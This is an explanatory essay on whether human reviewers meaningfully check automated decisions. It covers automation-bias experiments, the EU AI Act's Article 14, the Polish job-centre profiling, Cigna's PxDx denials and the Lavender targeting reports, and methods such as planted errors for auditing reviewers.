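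These figures can differ greatly depending on how a platform calculates them. Suppose software removes a million posts, 20,000 users complain, and staff restore 5,000 posts. The platform could report that it reversed 0.5% of all removals or 25% of disputed removals. Neither figure is the error rate, because many people whose posts the software wrongly removed will not have complained. If reviewers re-decided 2,000 randomly chosen removals without knowing the software's decisions and found 160 mistakes, the platform could estimate an error rate of 8%, or about 80,000 posts. Article 15 does not prescribe a method, but a random sample is the obvious way to estimate the error rate honestly.

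The DSA thus comes closest to combining the two approaches, because it uses statistics to assess the system as a whole and has a person review decisions that someone objects to. The UK's safeguards for automated decisions have a similar structure, and both depend on people complaining. Relying on complaints is easier to defend for a deleted post, which the platform can restore, than for a benefit refusal that leaves someone unable to pay the rent while they wait.

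### Weapons

Military rules use broader wording. The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons, last revised in 2023, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. US officials have described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the circumstances.

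The directive is more specific about what happens before use. The military must test weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. These steps resemble the first stage of Green's proposal but do not require public approval. The requirement for human judgment is separate from the tests, which provide evidence that a weapon works as intended.

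At the UN, government experts have been negotiating a text on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and were due to report to its review conference in November 2026. The draft they discussed in 2025 would require human judgment and control suited to the context in which a weapon operates. Its measures include limits on the types of target and on where and how long the weapon operates. People would set these limits before the weapon acts, much as Baum and colleagues propose for AI agents.

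Neither text mentions sampled review. Reviewing a sample of past strikes might help officers set tighter limits for later ones, but it could not reverse a strike on the wrong target.

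## Whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Rules that require a person to check a machine's output before treatment is denied, a face match is used or a benefit is refused depend on that person noticing when the machine is wrong. If reviewers rarely notice, their review adds little protection for the people affected, and reviewing every case loses most of its practical advantage over checking a sample.

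Poor reviewers are also a problem for an agency that relies on sampling, because its 95% agreement rate uses caseworkers' decisions as the standard for correctness. But a caseworker who decides claims very well alone, and so provides a good benchmark in a blind study, may still be a bad overseer who lets the model's mistakes through after seeing its answer. Another caseworker may resist the model's influence but be less accurate than it is, so that most of their corrections add errors.

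### Early experiments with risk scores

Ben Green, who later proposed that agencies test people and algorithms together before use, began with experiments on American bail decisions. In June 2018, for *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 online workers each read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Some workers also saw the predictions of a statistical tool that the researchers had built to resemble those used in American courts. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes.

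Among defendants who caused no trouble, people without the tool wrongly rated 17.7% as high risk, compared with 14.8% for people who saw its predictions and 10.1% for the tool alone. The predictions helped, but people who saw them still raised nearly 50% more false alarms than the tool alone. Only 24% of them did better than the tool over their 25 cases.

The tool made many mistakes for reviewers to catch. Given one defendant who went on to cause trouble and one who didn't, it would rate the first as riskier only 67% of the time. Reviewers changed its predictions in about six cases out of ten, and on balance made them worse. They also raised its risk estimate for 30% of black defendants but only 22% of white ones.

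Participants who felt more confident did slightly worse, and participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases. They could generally tell how strongly the tool had influenced them, but not whether they should have relied on it. This is a difficulty for a law that calls for overseers to be aware of over-reliance.

### Professionals who had been warned

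*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

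About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Both systems were conventional machine-learning models, not language models. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of system had produced them, and warned the generic system's users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic, including gender, had affected an applicant's grade.

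The professionals followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. People who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the generic system favoured men. The fair system did not remove bias based on nationality.

The professionals did not follow either system very closely, though. Even when the overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They earned no more than professionals without a system, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. But the generic system's prejudice still influenced the professionals enough to change who got the job.

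EU Policy Lab (2025), which presented the results for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well, but it is weaker evidence on whether reviewers catch individual mistakes, because choosing a man over a woman is not an identifiable error in any single pair. The bias showed up only when the researchers pooled nearly 17,000 choices. Participants also earned more by following the generic system than by ignoring it, so they risked losing money if they resisted its bias. That incentive may be realistic, since participants said in follow-up interviews and workshops that they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

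### People, machines and the two together

The result of a single experiment may depend on its particular task, so pooled results are stronger evidence. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To put different kinds of score on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

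People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 for tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as a caseworker does. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

The average conceals two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One group of researchers had used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks, including these two:

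| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

For every 100 bird photographs, the AI got 27 wrong and people using it got 10 wrong. They must have avoided at least 17 of its 27 errors, which is good oversight. For every 100 hotel reviews, the AI got 27 wrong and people using it got 31 wrong. They may have corrected some of the AI's mistakes there too, but they replaced even more of its right answers with wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, but the pooled figures cannot confirm this.

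Newer models have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as systems built on language models, using 420 papers and almost none of the earlier studies. As of 26 October 2026, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. Without eight unusual experiments, the shortfall is 0.20. The 2024 and 2026 estimates overlap, so they don't show that the shortfall has grown.

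The 2026 result is only indirect evidence about a benefits office. It covers only peer-reviewed experiments, many of which probably used models older than those now on sale. The search for experiments began with two databases and twelve earlier reviews. Most of those reviews were about education, programming, creative work and medicine, and none was specifically about hiring or public administration. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and little of that variation was due to chance.

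Vaccaro and colleagues faced the same problem as the benefits agency, because AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for their paper. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI agent from a different model family checked another 30. That agent agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the data from 30 papers. Vaccaro and colleagues say that this agreement does not establish accuracy, since different models may make similar errors. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in up to about 10% of the full set.

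### Why a better model is harder to correct

Reviewers who fail to beat the machine may still provide useful oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of effectiveness. In a handover, people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, the most demanding level, the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The pooled experiments mostly show that synergy is rare. Caseworkers who take over whenever the model can't read a payslip may be useful even if second-guessing its other decisions would do harm.

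Still, reviewers who correct many errors can add even more, and whether they do depends on how often the model is wrong as well as on their own skill. Reviewers reduce the number of errors only if:

model's error rate × share of errors caught > (1 − model's error rate) × share of correct decisions spoiled

The table shows the highest rate at which caseworkers can change the model's correct decisions without adding more errors than they fix, assuming they catch 60% of its errors.

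| Model's error rate | Most correct decisions they can spoil | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7% | 15 |
| 5% | 3.2% | 32 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 165 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 1,665 |

A caseworker who greatly improved a mediocre model's decisions can introduce errors once the model is upgraded, even if the caseworker works exactly as before.

*Humanwashing*, a critique of the phrase "human in the loop" by Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), compares the phrase to greenwashing when nobody has shown what the human adds. It goes too far in inferring from the 2024 figures that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. When the AI was better than people, its users improved on people working alone by 0.74, more than in the average experiment. An office that moves from manual to assisted decisions would normally still gain, though less than it could have from the model alone.

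The calculation also supports sending reviewers to the decisions most likely to be wrong. In the agency's blind study, caseworkers disputed half of the model's refusals. Suppose they were right in half of those disputes, so that a quarter of all refusals are wrong. Caseworkers who catch 60% of the wrongful refusals would then reduce the total number of errors as long as they mistakenly overturn fewer than 20% of the correct ones. Their mistakes would also be wrongful grants, which are less harmful than wrongful refusals. Review could therefore be well worth having for the 500 refusals even if it would be harmful across all 10,000 claims.

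### What makes reviewers better or worse

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a second experiment by Green and Chen, from March 2019, that compared several ways of presenting a risk score to 1,156 people assessing defendants and 732 assessing loan applicants. In both settings, the best results came from people who made their own prediction before seeing the tool's and could then revise it. Even this group did not learn to rely on the tool more when it was accurate and less when it was not.

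An agency could copy the procedure by recording a caseworker's decision before revealing the model's. This would save no time, because the caseworker would still have to decide each claim from the file, but it would prevent them from simply adopting the model's answer. Seeing a model's answer can influence people very strongly, as it did the crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's suggested labels. The agency would also get a blind agreement rate for the claims it reviewed this way.

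Explanations have a more doubtful record. In the 2024 synthesis, neither explanations nor a statement of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In the 2026 synthesis, AI help improved people's performance more when it came with explanations. That doesn't show that they caught more errors, because an explanation may just persuade people to follow the AI, which raises their scores if the AI is better than they are. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre study could see on the screen that a candidate had gained marks for being male, but this did not stop them from following the AI.

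Even when told the actual outcome after each prediction, people using a prediction tool in Green and Chen's experiment did not reliably outperform people without one. Benefits caseworkers rarely get such immediate feedback. They may hear about a wrongful refusal months later, if the claimant appeals, and may never hear about most wrongful grants.

Reviewers' expertise matters, but a job title is weak evidence of it. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, though participant type made no significant difference in their 2024 analysis. The bird and hotel tasks suggest that the relevant expertise is skill at the particular task. The Joint Research Centre's professionals were experienced, and over half often used decision-support tools, but they had no special knowledge of who would be quick at arithmetic. A caseworker who has applied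 the income rules for ten years may be much more like the people identifying birds.

The experiments are least informative about cases where the reviewer has information the model lacks. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave their systems only information that the professionals also had. Green and Chen gave participants the five facts their tool used plus race and gender, neither of which is a legitimate reason to keep someone in jail. These designs make the comparison fair, but they remove the main advantage a caseworker would have. A caseworker who reads the handwritten note on the seasonal worker's payslip about a late payment has a reason to override the model that no participant in these studies could have had. The professionals in the follow-up interviews similarly said that their value lay in assessing an applicant's specific situation.

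This may be why dividing the work looks promising. The 2026 synthesis found better results when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, including when compared with whichever did better alone. At the agency, the model might add up the income while a caseworker decides which payments count as income. The evidence is only suggestive, because experiments that divide the work may differ from others in other ways too. Only three experiments in the 2024 synthesis assigned separate parts of the task in advance.

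The effect of workload is harder to assess from these studies. Psychologists mostly explain automation bias by where people direct their attention, and tiredness and heavy workloads are among its suspected causes. But half of the participants in the 2018 experiment finished all 25 predictions, the tutorial and two surveys within 12 minutes, a session too short to show how they would have done after hundreds of files in a day.

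### What the Act requires about automation bias

The employer, not the company that built the model, controls several of these conditions. But Article 14 of the AI Act makes awareness of automation bias the provider's concern, and Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention the bias.

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that, as far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The vendor can control the screen design and the instructions, but not how many files a caseworker handles or whether managers disapprove of overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act should be read as placing a duty on deployers too, and that the competence, training and support "necessary" under Article 26 should depend on what overseers are expected to do under Article 14. On this reading, the benefits agency must make its caseworkers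 aware of automation bias to the extent that it controls the causes. They call this interpretation plausible, and no court has yet ruled on it.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a vendor can't comply just by warning in the manual that people tend to trust machines too much. Because Article 14 demands that people can oversee the system "effectively", they say, someone has to check whether the measures actually made overseers aware of this tendency. They suggest that if caseworkers over-rely on the model, this could itself be evidence of a breach. If awareness proves inadequate, they conclude, the article would require proportionate measures that research has shown to reduce the bias.

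Their opponents' narrow reading fits the wording, since the paragraph requires only awareness. But the experiments suggest that requiring only awareness would be rather pointless. The Joint Research Centre's participants received a clear warning about their system, and the 2018 participants could tell how far the tool had swayed them, yet neither group was good at judging when to follow the advice.

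Proving a breach would be difficult. One bad approval doesn't show automation bias, since the caseworker might have reached the same wrong result alone. Recreating the office's working conditions in an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material and the times recorded for each decision.

The experts would also need to know what the right decision was, which the law doesn't always specify. Suppose a vendor treats its hiring tool as fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so women's rate is 75% of men's. The tool fails the vendor's test, but an overseer might reasonably think the selection was fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind either of them to the 80% threshold. Nobody can show that bias kept the overseer from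 intervening without first establishing that the overseer should have intervened.

The Act also mentions over-reliance on AI but not under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a vendor eager to comply might design its system to encourage too many overrides. They suggest that the Act's wording could reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as power does not shift to machines. That choice may be sensible when a system recommends refusing benefits, because the extra errors would mostly favour claimants. It is harder to defend when an override can hurt someone, as when an official rejects a correct recommendation to grant benefits. The Commission's own researchers found mainly under-reliance, with professionals discarding advice that would have helped them.

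Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The draft standard's heading on testing for automation bias is a partial step towards this. Even with full compliance, the GDPR would still apply. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that under the SCHUFA judgment a decision can still count as automated, however well the vendor and the agency informed the person who signed it.

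### What each position can take from the experiments

Having a caseworker review every file often produces worse results than a good model would achieve alone, and supporters of statistical evidence can fairly point this out. But an agency that uses this argument must first show that its model is better than its caseworkers, and it can't do that by measuring how often the two agree. It would need an outside standard, such as appeal outcomes. The bail researchers had one because they knew which defendants had turned up in court.

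Hiding the model's answer from reviewers prevents automation bias, but their own preferences can still affect their decisions. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study favoured women and Germans when they worked without AI. A model that shared those preferences would have matched their choices more often than one that ignored gender and nationality, so the less fair model could have had the higher blind agreement rate.

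The results weaken the argument that each affected person is owed a reviewer, but only if the reviewer's job is to improve accuracy. They also suggest what a worthwhile review would involve. A caseworker who looks at every refusal, decides before seeing the model's answer, and can read the payslips and phone the claimant has most of the advantages that participants in the experiments lacked. The hiring managers the UK regulator studied had almost none of these advantages, since they glanced at red-rated candidates after seeing the rating.

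Having people who are able to intervene does not ensure effective oversight. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study could choose either applicant every time. They also had a warning about the system and an explanation of each grade, which is a good part of what Article 14 lists, but they did not prevent the discrimination. An auditor who checked only their powers and briefing would have found their oversight adequate. The problem became visible only in statistics on their combined choices, so an agency that relies on capable overseers has to measure the overseers' results as well as the model's.

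The evidence on all three sides comes mostly from experiments in which participants' decisions had no real consequences. The 2018 participants earned $3.54 on average, and no defendant was jailed because of their answers. A caseworker who signs a refusal and may have to defend it at an appeal could well read more carefully. But if a manager queries every override, the caseworker could read less carefully, or notice a mistake and let it pass. Errors are also much rarer in a good benefits system than in these experiments. If the model is wrong on one claim in a hundred, a caseworker who reads 20 files a day will see about one mistake a week, and must stay attentive through all the correct decisions to catch it.

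## How to tell real review from routine approval

The acceptance rate doesn't show how many of the model's mistakes reviewers missed. A manager who wants to know whether that caseworker is still paying attention will probably look at it first, because the software already records it. Suppose two offices each review the model's decisions on 1,000 claims, approving 980 and changing 20, so both have an acceptance rate of 98%. At the first office, the model got 22 claims wrong and the caseworkers caught 20, so 2 wrong decisions went out. At the second, the model got 200 wrong and the caseworkers again caught 20, so 180 went out.

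The share of decisions that reviewers change depends on three things the manager doesn't know:

share changed = model's error rate × share of errors caught + (1 − model's error rate) × share of correct decisions spoiled

Many combinations of values on the right give the same 2% on the left, so an agency and a claimant can both cite the same acceptance rate to support opposing arguments. Such disputes have arisen over real systems.

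### Polish job centres

In 2014, Poland's job centres began using a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of information, some of them from an interview in which the clerk matched each answer to a list. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. Most of the support went to the second group, while the third, about 30% of people, got very little.

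Clerks could accept or refuse the computer's result, and according to early statistics they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions, uses the figure as evidence that human control was weak in practice. It reports that clerks mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail and also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it hard to change a person's category.

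The labour ministry had intended the system to be advisory, with staff keeping the final say. But it also wanted job centres to decide in a more standardised way, which gave clerks a reason not to overrule the system. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres said that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said that the system should change. An office could dislike the three groups without thinking that a particular person was in the wrong one, but these answers make it hard to believe that clerks accepted 99% of results because they thought they were right.

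The override rate may also have understated the clerks' influence. Staff sometimes adjusted decisions to suit the unemployed person's expectations. A clerk who did this by choosing a different answer during the interview would have changed the result without recording an override. Practice also varied between offices. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same system, attributes clerks' capacity for oversight to policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. An override rate of 1% could therefore have different causes in different offices.

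Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have specified in law what data the system could use. The government then decided to abolish the system by December 2019. The override rate was part of the public criticism, but the Court's objection would have applied however often clerks changed the results.

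### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a process that the American health insurer Cigna used for certain tests and treatments. Software compared the procedure on each bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. If they did not match, one of the company's doctors signed the denial. According to internal documents, the doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

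Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna Healthcare (2023) later said that the software was not AI, that it covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, and that it paid the vast majority of claims automatically. The company added that patients had already received the treatment and that most would face no extra cost. In a lawsuit that patients brought in California, it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company said that doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim.

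The reported number of denials gives a rough check on review time without relying on the disputed average. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. If that doctor had worked eight hours a day for 40 days and done nothing else, each claim would have received less than ten seconds. That might be enough time to compare two codes, but not to read a medical record. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patient records. Much of the dispute is therefore about what a doctor has to look at before the result counts as a medical decision.

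A federal judge partly addressed this question in March 2025, in a case against Cigna. The patients' insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejects Cigna's reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

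At that stage, the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so it did not decide whether the average was correct. It dismissed some of the claims and found that Cigna had not used PxDx on three of the six patients who sued, which suggests how hard it is for people outside a company to tell how it handled their case. In August 2026, both sides had nearly finished exchanging documents. Under their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they would argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

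### A sample that reportedly led to fewer checks

The third case is the closest to what the benefits agency wants to do. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six intelligence officers, described Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to identify people in Gaza as targets (Fortune, 2024). The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army approved the automatic adoption of Lavender's lists after intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred targets by hand (reproduced by iSideWith). The sample reportedly showed that Lavender identified links with Hamas with 90% accuracy.

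After that, the officers said, nobody required them to check why the system had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence. According to Common Dreams, they briefly confirmed that the target was male before an attack on a house. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reports that some of these reviews took 20 seconds.

The military disputes this account, saying that the system's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, it described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he was deeply troubled by the reports.

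If the officers' account is right, the main problem was that the remaining check could not find most of the system's mistakes, and a larger sample would not have fixed that. With 270 correct results out of 300, the confidence interval would run from about 86% to 93%. But 90% accuracy means that about 100 of every 1,000 people on the list had no link to Hamas. An officer who only confirms that a target is male will catch the system's mistakes about women but miss every man it wrongly linked to Hamas. The sample measured how often the system was right, but not whether an officer could tell in 20 seconds when it was wrong. The officer's ability to do so became more important once the army had dropped the other checks.

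The AI Act does not cover military systems, so the case does not bear directly on Article 14. But a benefits agency could make the same mistake if it used its 95% agreement rate as a reason to cut the time caseworkers spend on each refusal.

### Planting errors

An agency can test directly which errors reviewers catch by planting some, as AESIA and the EDPS both recommend in some form. Someone outside the review team takes closed claims for which a panel has established the right answer, attaches a wrong recommendation to each, and mixes them into the ordinary queue. The reviewers know that the agency plants files but not which ones. The system must stop decisions on planted files from reaching real claimants.

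Suppose two caseworkers at the same office each review 1,000 ordinary claims and 50 planted errors. The model gets 2% of ordinary claims wrong, or 20 for each caseworker. The last three rows of the table assume that each caseworker catches real errors about as often as planted ones.

| | First caseworker | Second caseworker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claims approved | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 980 of 1,000 (98%) |
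| Planted errors caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| 95% confidence interval for the catch rate | 78% to 97% | 3% to 22% |
| Real errors caught | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct decisions changed by mistake | 2 | 18 |
| Wrong ordinary decisions sent out | 4 | 36 |

The two intervals are far apart, so 50 planted errors are more than enough to distinguish these caseworkers. Their acceptance rates can't distinguish them, because counting 100,000 ordinary claims for each would only confirm more precisely that both approve 98%. Although the two look the same on the usual report, the second caseworker sends out more wrong decisions than the model would have alone.

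The test takes time. If a caseworker reads 20 files a day and one in 40 contains a planted error, the agency needs 100 working days to plant 50. Planting errors more often would be faster, but it would probably make caseworkers look more alert than they are in an ordinary week. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. A better way to save time is to pool the results of ten caseworkers, who would get through 50 planted errors in two weeks, although this gives a catch rate for the team and not for each person.

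A caseworker who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50 errors. The agency therefore also needs to include files whose recommendations are known to be correct and count how many of those recommendations the caseworker changes.

The hardest part is choosing which mistakes to plant. A test full of obvious errors, such as incomes with an extra zero, would make reviewers seem better at catching mistakes than they are. The planted errors should resemble the ones the model really makes, which the agency can find in appeals and earlier reviews. The agency can't plant a mistake that nobody there recognises as one, such as the caseworkers' shared mistake about summer wages.

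### Fake guns in real suitcases

Airports have used this method, which security staff call threat image projection, for decades. Software in many X-ray machines occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener has to flag it within a set time. A message then shows whether the screener caught or missed a test image, or flagged a bag that contained none.

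Immediate feedback makes the test a form of training too. Planted files could give benefits caseworkers the same immediate feedback, which they rarely get from real claims.

In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether airports could use the results to assess individual screeners. They advised pooling enough data for a meaningful statistical analysis and using a large library of images representative of the objects screeners have to find. They also warned that some images are much harder than others, depending on the angle of the object, what lies on top of it and how full the bag is. Unless the assessment accounts for this, a screener who happens to get easy images will seem better than a colleague who does not. The same problem applies to caseworkers, because a mistake in a two-page claim is easier to find than one in a file with forty payslips.

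Governments mostly keep current detection rates secret, so the best-known published results come from a related test in which undercover investigators carry forbidden objects through checkpoints. US congressional auditors reported in 2000 that screeners missed 13% of the objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. In 2015, ABC News reported that investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Even with only 70 attempts, the interval for the share caught runs from about 1% to 12%. These tests covered body searches as well as X-ray images, so they do not measure how well screeners read the images.

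An acceptance rate would have been useless here, because bombs are far rarer than benefit refusals and a screener who let every bag through would be right nearly every time. But planted tests are easier to design for screeners than for caseworkers, because everyone agrees on what a gun is. Before an agency plants a wrong decision about undue hardship, its panel has to agree that the decision is wrong.

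### Other ways to check a reviewer

Another caseworker can re-decide some of the files a colleague approved, without seeing the colleague's answer or the model's. This uses real cases, so nobody has to invent convincing mistakes, but it takes far more work. The first two caseworkers in the table each approved 980 claims, the first with 2 errors and the second with 18. If the agency had 300 of each caseworker's approvals decided again, it would expect to find about one error by the first and five or six by the second. If the person rechecking got 1% of files wrong, that would add about three false disputes to each count and make the difference harder to see. That person may also share the office's bad habits.

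Re-reading only the 20 decisions that each caseworker changed takes much less work. At this office, a panel would soon find that 18 of the first caseworker's changes were right and 18 of the second's were wrong. But at the two offices described at the start, every change was right, so the panel could not tell the office that missed 2 errors from the one that missed 180.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, but it is better evidence of routine approval than of real review. Ten seconds is too short to read forty payslips, so a log full of ten-second approvals is good evidence that nobody read them. A log full of ten-minute approvals proves much less, because the file may have been open while the caseworker did something else. Averages are also misleading, as with the hiring managers who studied the green candidates and glanced at the red ones. The necessary time also depends on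 the decision. Cigna could fairly say that a doctor needs only a moment to see that a diagnosis is not on a list, but this is a poor defence if the doctor is supposed to consider the patient as well as the list.

Reversals on appeal reflect a fresh opinion, often from outside the organisation, but they cover only the cases that people appeal. PBS News Hour reports that American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Cigna expected appeals against only 5% of PxDx denials, according to a company document that ProPublica saw.

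People can use reversal rates to support almost any conclusion. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, traces posts about an AI with a "90% error rate" to a 2023 lawsuit over an algorithm that the insurer UnitedHealth used for elderly patients. The complaint based this figure on denials that patients had appealed, so, like an online platform's reversal rate, it is not the error rate for all decisions. UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions. A member of Congress made a more careful argument about Cigna in a letter described by ProPublica. The member cited a reversal rate of about 80% for appeals against refusals to approve treatment in advance, and argued only that if PxDx appeals went the same way, patients were probably paying for care that Cigna should have covered.

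A failed appeal doesn't prove that the decision was correct either. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer overturned the denial. If van Terheyden had given up after the first appeal, Cigna's statistics would have counted the denial as confirmed. Some systems produce no reversals at all. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that Poland's profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal.

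An auditor can also read the reasons that reviewers give. Van Terheyden's second letter contained a specific reason, that the records showed no previously documented vitamin D deficiency. It was a bad reason, because the test was meant to find out whether there was a deficiency, and it had found one. Written reasons let an outsider see such faults, but a caseworker can paste in the model's explanation or use the same sentence for every file. The agency would learn more by asking for a fact that is in the file but not in the model's output, such as which month's payslip was the highest. If it asks for reasons only when caseworkers change a decision, approving becomes the easier choice, and the acceptance rate will probably rise.

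Finally, someone can ask reviewers about their work or watch them do it. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys of how often people override AI systems, combined with research that follows their daily routines. Reviewers may not admit to approving files unread, and they behave differently when someone is watching. Still, the Polish evaluation found dissatisfaction that the override statistics did not show, and clerks could explain that they lacked time and feared their supervisors.

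### When the measure becomes a target

All these measures become less reliable once people's jobs or an organisation's compliance depend on them. Suppose a regulator considers a 98% acceptance rate suspicious and requires caseworkers to change at least 5% of decisions. The first caseworker in the table has changed 20 of 1,000 and would have to change 30 more. Only 2 errors remain among the 980 approved claims, so the caseworker would have to change at least 28 correct decisions to meet the requirement.

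A required agreement rate can discourage caseworkers from correcting errors they find. Suppose managers expect caseworkers to agree with the model at least 98% of the time, and parliament then changes the income rules. The model now gets 60 claims in 1,000 wrong. A caseworker who catches 90% of these errors finds 54, but can change only 20 decisions without missing the target. The other 34 claimants get a decision that the caseworker knows is wrong. The agreement rate stays at 98%, so managers see no sign that the model has a problem. The same pressure can exist without a written target. Polish clerks who worried about what a supervisor would say had a similar reason to agree.

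Neither maximum nor minimum time targets ensure careful review. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards on how fast they cleared PxDx cases. For other work, dashboards from early 2022 listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance, according to an article reposted by PNHP, an American doctors' group. A former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues saying they could not do the cases well in that time. A minimum time would not necessarily lead to better reviews, because caseworkers could meet it by leaving files open.

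Planted errors can also be gamed, though less easily. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, especially if the agency reuses files, and can warn one another. If bonuses depend on the catch rate, caseworkers will question anything unusual and make more needless changes. Managers who need a good result for the regulator have a reason to plant easy mistakes. An outside auditor could choose the files instead and replace them regularly, just as airports need to refresh their image libraries.

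The agency would also get more honest results if it checked working conditions after a bad score before blaming anyone. If the second caseworker catches 5 of 50 planted errors while handling 400 files a day, the agency could cut the load to 40 files a day and repeat the test. If the catch rate rises to 80%, that would mean the workload was the problem, while a rate still at 10% would suggest a problem with training, the screen design or the caseworker.
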